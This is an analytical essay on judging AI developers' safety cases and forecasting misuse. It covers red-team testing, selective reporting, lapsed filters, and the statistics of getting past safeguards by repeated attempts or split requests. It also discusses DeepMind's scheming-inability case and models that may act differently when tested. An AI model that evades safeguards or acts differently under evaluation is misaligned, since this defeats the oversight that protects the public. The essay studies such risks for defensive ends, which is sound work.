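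The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in the same year, and its researchers have since written several templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies. To justify releasing a model despite the danger of misuse, Shah and colleagues plan to argue either that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that safeguards keep people from using the ones it has. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that each serious risk is low. Anthropic publishes its own reasoning in a risk report every three to six months.

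### From the top claim to the evidence

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the UK institute, wrote a case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters on questions and answers, identity checks, account bans, and rewards for people who report a way past the other defences.

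The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a set threshold. It depends on smaller claims, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant could raise risk above the threshold in only one way, by helping novices along one route to harm | Experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities |
| The test requests resemble what those novices would ask | Expert judgement |
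| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use | A comparison of the two versions |
| The testers are more capable than the novices and want to succeed | Their credentials, pay and resources |
| The model behaves in the test as it does in use | Reasons to think that exceptions are unlikely |
| The developer has not overestimated how much time bans cost an attacker | A separate test, plus expert judgement |
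| The risk model does not understate today's risk | Expert judgement |
| It also does not understate the risk if the safeguards suddenly failed | Expert judgement |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | The developer's own policy |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's own commitments, and the view that no outsider is likely to remove them |

The risk model turns the test results into an amount of harm. In simplified form:

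added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the assistant − chance without it)

Safeguards reduce the chance of success by wasting an attacker's time. If a novice needs 100 hours of work with an unprotected assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes another 300, the novice's chance of success after 400 hours is the same as it would have been after 100 without safeguards, and many novices will have given up by then.

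Suppose 100 people a year make a serious attempt, each success does $1 billion of damage, and the assistant raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.15%. The assistant then adds $50 million of expected damage a year, so a developer with a threshold of $60 million could release it. If 150 people a year made an attempt, the added expected damage would be $75 million and the safety case would fail, even though the assistant and its safeguards were the same.

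Clymer and colleagues model users as adversaries and the developer as cooperative. A reader who doubts that the developer is cooperative has to ask who the users really are, how hard the testers tried, which results the developer reported, and whether the safeguards will keep running.

### Who the users are

The novices in Clymer and colleagues' example have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Experts estimate how many such people there are and write the requests that the testers try to get answered. A self-interested developer could choose experts who tend to give low estimates, without falsifying anything.

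Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their model's assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, it could test harmful requests that are especially close to harmless ones. If people can't get the assistant to answer those, they probably can't get it to answer more blatant ones. But Clymer and colleagues warn that an overly cautious developer will raise false alarms and burden itself unnecessarily.

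An honest company can also overlook a group of users. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider the platforms on which contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors vetted these people, but many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic later wrote that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

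A full list of everyone with access, and how each person gets it, would have exposed this gap. Outsiders could also write their own threat model before seeing the company's, to avoid repeating its omissions. Records of real misuse attempts would show whether actual attackers resemble the imagined one, although estimating how many malicious users exist is a separate problem.

### How hard the testers tried

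Finding no way past a safeguard is good evidence that none exists only if the testers would probably have found one that did. Suppose a reader thinks the safeguard is equally likely to have a serious hole or not. If a team that would find such a hole 90% of the time reports nothing, the reader should be 91% sure there isn't one. If the team would find it only 30% of the time, the reader should be 59% sure.

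The imaginary developer therefore pays its testers large sums for getting past the safeguards. The testers own no shares in the company, have at least the resources and information a novice would have, and keep searching after the release. A developer that wanted its testers to find little could instead pay them a flat fee and give them a week to search. Both developers could truthfully report that outside experts had found no serious flaw.

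To judge a test result without trusting the developer, a reader needs to know how long the testers worked, what they could see and how the developer paid them. The developer could also plant known weaknesses and publish the share the testers found.

The UK AI Security Institute provides another check. It found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Safeguards are getting better, but a company that reports no holes after a short search has probably not searched hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, judged from Anthropic's August report that the institute was much better at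 finding new holes than the company's other methods.

All these tests also depend on the model behaving the same way under test as in ordinary use, which it might not do if it were itself adversarial.

### Which results reach the reader

Suppose a safe system always passes a certain test and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. A reader who starts at even odds and learns that a system passed should put the probability that it is safe at 1 / (1 + 0.2), or 83%. But if the developer ran five independent tests of this kind and reported only the best result, an unsafe system had a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of passing at least one. The reader should then put the probability at only 1 / (1 + 0.67), or about 60%.

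| Tests run | Chance that an unsafe system passes at least one | Confidence if the developer reports only the best result | Confidence if it reports every result and all are passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 36% | 74% | 96% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% | More than 99.99% |

More testing makes a report more convincing if it includes every result, but less convincing if it includes only the best ones. Reporting only the best of five results weakens the evidence as much as switching to a test that unsafe systems pass 67% of the time.

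The reader usually doesn't know how many tests the developer ran. A reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that the reported test was the only one, and a 10% chance that it was the best of five, should be 80% sure that the system is safe. A reader who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely should be 70% sure. So two readers can see the same result and disagree by ten percentage points only because one trusts the developer more.

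A developer can report selectively without meaning to deceive anyone. When a model fails a test, its engineers may blame the test, fix it and run it again. Sometimes they will be right, but they are less likely to look for faults in a test the model passed.

The remedy is to announce the tests in advance, as medical researchers do for clinical trials, and then publish every result or show an outsider the complete logs. In September 2026, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic for this kind of detail after the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three security incidents. The office complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the review covered, or whether it could confirm that there had been no other incidents.

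### Whether the safeguards stay on

The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example gives itself a month to respond when its tests predict that risk will pass the threshold. In one simulation, someone discovers a method that defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a month is fast enough. A month would be too slow if an attacker could do great harm within days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

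The main evidence that the developer will act in time is its own promise to do so. A self-interested developer might delay if restricting access would drive away customers. Even a cooperative developer can't respond until it notices something is wrong.

On Anthropic's contractor platforms, that took eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of the platforms' roughly 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious messages. In the simulation, three months were enough for the risk to pass the threshold.

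When Anthropic found the gap, it had a model read every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger in practice. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that other, unknown gaps exist, and it has raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

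Nothing in this account suggests bad faith, since Anthropic disclosed the failure itself. But a reader who rightly trusted Anthropic's motives, and therefore assumed its filters were working, would have been wrong. In a second incident on the same platforms, contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of confirming an outside tip, but by then the access had been open for several weeks.

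Anthropic promises in its policy to maintain the safeguards described in its risk reports, or to track and report noteworthy changes. This lets readers learn about a lapse, though perhaps months later. They could rely less on the promise if outsiders regularly sent test requests through every route into the model, including the one contractors use, and if an alarm went off whenever a filter stopped producing records. The evaluators Amodei has promised to embed at Anthropic could do these checks.

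### Paper safety

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the aircraft's safety case only about a year earlier. In the Nimrod Review (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe.

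Haddon-Cave found that the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, having flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems left many of the hazards unresolved and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without reading the reports. Outside review is therefore a weak safeguard if the reviewer shares the author's assumption.

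Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias. People whose task is to show that a system is safe, even honest people, tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson proposed having engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

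In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues have the same worry about AI developers that write their own cases, and also expect overconfidence, groupthink and deference to authority. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision. They complain that AI safety cases usually start too late, when a company tests a finished model and reports that it found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the case before training and continue it until they retire the model. This would also make selective reporting harder, because the company would record its reasoning before it knew the results.

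### Arguing against your own case

Supporters of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a problem and try to counter it by making challenges to the argument part of the process. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a systematic search for "defeaters", or reasons an argument might fail. The developer records each defeater with its answer, and may also write a counter-case, an argument that the top claim is false. Outside reviewers help, but they usually arrive towards the end, so the search for defeaters has to go on at every step.

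Clymer and colleagues suggested in 2024 that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. In either format, a developer arguing against itself can still choose weak objections. Searching for defeaters, or reasons the safety argument might fail, corrects an honest developer's bias, but a self-interested developer's case needs to be challenged by someone who benefits from refuting it.

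Another reply is that developers should state how confident they are. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme, meaning secretly work against their developers. DeepMind listed important objections to its own case and concluded that the case would still hold in the near future. But it did not analyse how much depended on each claim or how confident it needed to be in each. The review recommends that developers at least say which parts they think are weakest, and that reviewers ideally decide this for themselves before reading the developer's answer.

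The confidence stated for each claim matters because small doubts add up. The misuse example above depends on ten claims. If each were 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%. At 99% each, it would be about 90%. The system may be safe even if one of the claims is false, so these figures are not the probability that it is safe.

### A company's report and an outsider's review

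In May 2026, METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with the conclusion of one section of Anthropic's February risk report but found the evidence for it inadequate (METR, 2026). The section argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic published its next risk report in August.

| | Anthropic's August report | METR's May review |
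|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons | The February report's section on automated research |
| Access | The company's own records and staff | The February report, some non-public material, and information from an earlier review |
| Conclusion | Risk is low | Risk is very low, but the report did not establish this |
| Kept from the public | Redacted passages, including one entire incident | The non-public material |

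Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as negative. Its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

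METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only the report to go on. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR therefore depended less on Anthropic's good faith than a reader of the report did.

The review also led to changes. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it published separate reviews of the original text and the planned revision. Together, they let readers see what the company got wrong before an outsider checked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the reviewers tried to mark where their conclusions drew on non-public evidence. Readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic on those passages.

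In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of a new internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. A pass on such a test is weak evidence even when the developer is completely honest.

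Mowshowitz found the arguments weaker than he had expected and leaned towards calling the risk "medium". He also objected to changes in the thresholds Anthropic measures itself against. For novel biological and chemical weapons, the threshold used to be a model that could "significantly help" an attacker and is now a model that can stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may already give attackers significant help but do not meet the new definition. The change may be sensible, but a reader who checks only whether a model crossed the threshold would not notice it.

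No independent body reviewed the whole August report before publication. Anthropic instead gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 judged the section on misalignment largely faithful, but called one part more reassuring than the full record supported. It also criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, instead of publishing a more abstract account. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. Mythos 5 is hardly independent of the company that built it, though its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

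Anthropic's policy requires it to commission an outside review of a report only when the model covered has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so extensive that outsiders could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees its governance, can request a review at any time but had not requested one. For a pilot report in 2025, however, the company showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

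Mowshowitz still counted the August report as moderately good news because Anthropic had volunteered so many embarrassing failures, but only on the condition that it had not left out the worst ones. Anthropic describes the published failures as a representative sample. If they are, they are evidence of candour as well as carelessness. Otherwise, the report is selective, like one that gives only the best of five test results. A reviewer who had read the unredacted text could tell the public whether the sample was representative without revealing any secrets.

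## How forecasts of misuse depend on users' intentions

There are only a few frontier developers, so a forecaster can study each one's record. Users have to be treated as a population. The basic estimate of serious misuse multiplies four figures:

successful attacks = number of users × share who want to do serious harm × share of those who are able to × chance of success

Suppose AI has one billion users, one in 100,000 of them wants to do serious harm, and one in 100 of those is able to. Then 100 people are both malicious and capable. If each has a 1% chance of success, one attack should succeed on average, and the chance of at least one success is 63%.

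This result depends on the number of users who are both malicious and capable, a tiny minority that is very hard to measure, and hardly at all on the typical user's good faith. A survey of 10,000 people would probably include nobody who wanted to do serious harm, and anyone it did include would have good reason to lie. Yet among a billion users, a share of one in a million would mean 1,000 such people, while one in 100 million would mean 10.

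### Fifty attempts

The chance of success depends on how often an attacker tries. If a safeguard stops a share s of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, then over n attempts

chance of getting through at least once = 1 − sⁿ

| Attempts | Safeguard stops 95% | Safeguard stops 99% | Safeguard stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
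| 200 | More than 99.9% | 87% | 18% |

A safeguard that stops 95% of attempts will usually stop a casual user, who gives up after one refusal. Someone who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. To reduce that chance to the casual user's 5%, the safeguard would have to stop 99.9% of attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A filter that blocks a request because of its subject will probably block the fiftieth wording too. In an extreme case, 5% of attackers know a trick that always works and the rest never get through. A test that gives each attacker one attempt would show that the safeguard stops 95% of attempts, but making 50 attempts would not help anyone. But attackers also learn from refusals and share the tricks that work, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

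Account bans also break the independence assumption. Suppose each blocked attempt carries a 20% chance of a permanent ban. An attacker with one account then gets through only 21% of the time, even if they keep trying until they are banned. With four replacement accounts, the figure rises to 69%.

Users who are banned or refused can sometimes find another account or model easily. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, the company's AI model, from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. For requests that Claude would refuse, the platform used a competitor's more permissive model. One developer's safeguards may therefore only lead a determined user to switch to another developer's model.

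In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated how long would-be attackers would keep trying to make a virus, using studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships as a rough check. Of those willing to spend a month on it, about 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year. By these estimates, if a safeguard stretched a three-month project to a year, three-quarters of the people who would have stayed with it would give up, even if the safeguard blocked no one outright.

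### How many people would try

Righetti, a researcher at the institute GovAI, applied a longer version of the basic formula to the threat of a lone attacker or very small group engineering a virus to start an epidemic. The table gives the central estimates for today and for a future with no new safeguards in which AI can coach people through the laboratory work and the planning.

| Group | People | Able to make a virus in a laboratory, today | Able to with AI coaching | Would try in a given year, today | Would try with AI coaching |
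|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |

After allowing for practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police, Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could do it today and 981,000 could with AI coaching. The estimated annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the people whom AI would make capable belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try.

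AI can also change what people intend. Righetti doubled the estimated share of non-PhDs who would try, reasoning that more people would attempt a plan that was more likely to work. On the table's figures, that adjustment accounts for roughly two-fifths of the risk with AI coaching, a share that a forecaster who assumed fixed intentions would leave out.

Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the estimates imply one attack about every 130 years today and every 20 years with AI coaching. An estimate of 100 malicious and capable people would therefore be far too high for this threat. The number could be much larger in a forecast of all serious cyberattacks.

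The share of people who would attempt misuse is among the hardest figures to estimate. For biology PhDs, Righetti's range runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a hundredfold difference that changes the estimated risk from that group in proportion. One reason to expect a low figure is that Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. Another is that an epidemic could kill a terrorist's own supporters, though this would be less of a deterrent to a loner, who has fewer supporters, or to a doomsday cult, which may not want to spare anyone.

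Public records may also miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti they believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Intelligence agencies may know more, but outsiders can't check their figures.

### A forecast that depends on companies

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey on the subject, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The survey asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models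 and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's answers.

| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

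The measures in the last row remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk, but they require companies to do a lot. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and stop users from getting around the safeguards. Suppliers of synthetic DNA in the major economies would have to check their customers and look for suspicious orders. Cooperative companies would do this anyway, and self-interested ones would if the law were enforced, but an attacker can look for a company that doesn't.

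Righetti noted in 2025 that government guidelines on screening were not legally binding and that practice varied a lot. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, recommends requiring American suppliers to screen every order above 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), including those from private companies.

Suppose the risk is 0.4% if the measures are in place and work, and 1.25% otherwise. Two forecasters could agree about how many terrorists there are and still differ about the risk. One who is 90% sure the measures are in place and work should estimate about 0.5%, while one who is 20% sure should estimate about 1.1%.

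Later evidence lowered the forecasts a little. The non-profit Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were completed by 6.6% of those with only the internet and 5.2% of those who also had AI models from mid-2025, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had expected 12% and 27%, respectively. After seeing the results, respondents cut their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Both estimates include laboratory accidents as well as deliberate misuse.

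The trial tested manual skill, using models that are now more than a year old. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI can bring people with limited training up to expert level or beyond on computer-based biology tasks. Anthropic says it can no longer rule out that its current models would give real help to a skilled user doing dangerous biological research. Parry and colleagues' respondents estimated that the annual risk would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

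### Models that nobody can switch off

The 0.4% forecast assumes that frontier models stay closed. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its maker can't ban users, count their attempts at misuse or repair the model's safeguards, and users can retrain it to stop refusing. Some open-weight models rarely refuse even without retraining. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was set.

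Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but not by much. In October 2026, Lee and Barry estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap for slightly older models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with a short lag, because closed models improve a lot in half a year.

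On these estimates, a closed developer with perfect safeguards would keep a new hacking ability from attackers for about half a year. Defenders could use that time to find and fix flaws, but fixing a flaw can also reveal it. Software developers often publish a repair before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the repair to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could do this for six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, which an attacker could afford without a government's budget.

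Z.ai at first took precautions against misuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By mid-October it was an open-weight model. Many researchers have concluded that powerful hacking AI cannot be kept in benign hands. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writes that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries no longer think it possible either.

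The lag in biology also seems to be short. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI by only a few months in both biology and hacking. But an attacker who wants to make a virus still needs materials and a laboratory. DNA screening works the same way whichever model the customer has used, so it should remain more effective than safeguards inside the models. The survey's 0.4% covers both measures together, so it does not show how much protection would remain if open-weight models caught up.

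### Who controls the controls

The obvious remedies for rogue users are to keep powerful models closed, check who the users are and monitor what they do. All of these give more power to whoever carries them out. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a scenario in which surveillance needed to stop rogue actors gradually expands into totalitarian control, and concludes that some misuse risks call for seemingly contradictory remedies.

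By the survey's figures, the whole package would cut the annual risk of a large epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. But suppose it also makes it easier for a company or government with exclusive access to AI to seize power. If a seizure of power would be as bad as the epidemic, the package is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 0.85 percentage points to the annual risk of a seizure. If it would be ten times as bad, the limit is 0.085 points. DNA screening provides some of the benefit without giving anyone control over AI, so the limit for closing the models should be lower still.

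A forecaster who assumes that users are dangerous and gatekeepers are honest will overestimate the value of restrictions. Anthropic, an AI developer with a stake in this argument, concludes from its biology cases that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. Developers would then decide whom to trust. Safer software and DNA screening protect people from rogue users without requiring developers to decide who may use AI.

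### What malicious users have done

Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, many of which aimed to make money. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents for nearly all the work of one theft, which reached about 200 customers of a single software provider. One attacker also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised as fully human, on which over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

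Other users worked for states or armed groups. A group whose methods match Russian state espionage had AI agents test whether security products could detect its malicious software, and rebuild the software until the products no longer detected it. Agents can repeat this process many times while the people running them do other work. In northern Yemen, a weapons cell used Claude to write guidance software, hiding its purpose and splitting the work across sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

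The five biology cases are harder to interpret. The users were working scientists, some of whom studied how to make viruses more transmissible, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. The same research could lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A user can therefore sincerely believe a project is benign when its sponsor intends harm, and no filter can detect the sponsor's intent from the user's requests.

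Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate what share of users is malicious. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but counting accounts is a poor way to count people. One Russian team that was building a drone swarm had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. The count also leaves out attackers who escaped detection or used open-weight models. For example, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found attackers using open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government.

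Some evidence comes from outside the AI companies. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

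Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026), or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures don't show how many attackers were responsible. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026).

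Security researchers used AI to help find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and word leaked before PHP released its fixes on 21 October. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). Five days is a short time, and careful attackers avoid notice, but a forecaster who had expected immediate chaos should still lower their estimate of how many people were ready and willing to cause it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described that month's run of disclosures as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working".

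### Profit and mass harm

Most of this evidence concerns people who want money or secrets. Extortionists deceive victims and look for ways around safeguards, as adversarial actors do, but they have a self-interested actor's reasons to stop. Better security makes the crime less profitable, and victims have to survive to pay. There were many thieves and spies before AI, so the rise in attacks mainly shows that their work has become easier. We can infer little from it about how many people want to kill at random.

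There is much less evidence of people wanting to cause an epidemic. One database that Righetti used lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and not all of them would have wanted an epidemic. None of Anthropic's published biology cases is a clear example of someone who did. The low count is only partly reassuring, because hardly anyone could have succeeded during that period, and some people who would have liked to try may never have begun.

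A forecaster should therefore estimate theft and mass murder separately. Multiplying the number of known cybercriminals by the damage a pandemic could do would greatly exaggerate the danger. Assuming that every attacker wants a ransom would leave out the rare person who wants to kill. The two estimates are still connected, because criminals sell stolen access and may not ask what the buyer wants it for. Criminals can also do more damage than they intend. The ShinyHunters affiliates who broke into an energy company claimed they could remotely control the current in customers' home electric-car chargers.

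## What AI developers have done so far

Developers are easier to judge than users because there are few of them and they make their promises in public. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to guard the weights of unreleased models, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. A company that broke its promises faced no penalty, and the White House created no way to check whether companies complied.

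### Eight pledges and thirty indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text. Companies scored 1 on an indicator if there was enough evidence that they had done what they promised, and 0 if there wasn't. Only material that the company itself had published by the end of 2024 counted as evidence. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, took the top six places with at least 60% each.

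These scores measure only what companies disclosed. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without saying so and scored zero on them. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Suppose 80% of companies guarded their weights well, but four-fifths of those withheld the details to avoid helping thieves. The average score would be 16%, and a company with a zero would still have a 76% chance of having good security. If instead only 17% of companies guarded their weights well and all of those published the details, the average would be almost the same, but every company with a zero would have poor security.

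Some low scores have other innocent explanations. Apple had five months between signing and the cut-off, while the first seven companies had 17. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a pledge to guard unreleased weights hardly applied to them.

A high score isn't strong evidence of good faith either. A company that cares only about profit may pay people who report security flaws and teach workers to use AI, because both are good for business. An observer can learn something from a kept promise only by knowing what the company would have done without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to publish what they did, partly to answer that question. The July 2023 pledges also covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company releasing only weaker models could comply without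 doing anything. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has since had panels of outside experts grade the companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep AI under control once it far surpasses humans. The panel considered a wider range of evidence than Wang and colleagues did, including answers to a questionnaire, but still depended heavily on what the companies chose to tell it.

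### Promises with a way out

Companies now make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks, which they write and can revise themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind had written in its own framework, revised two months earlier, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

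Anthropic's original 2023 policy promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. In February 2026 the company dropped that promise, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

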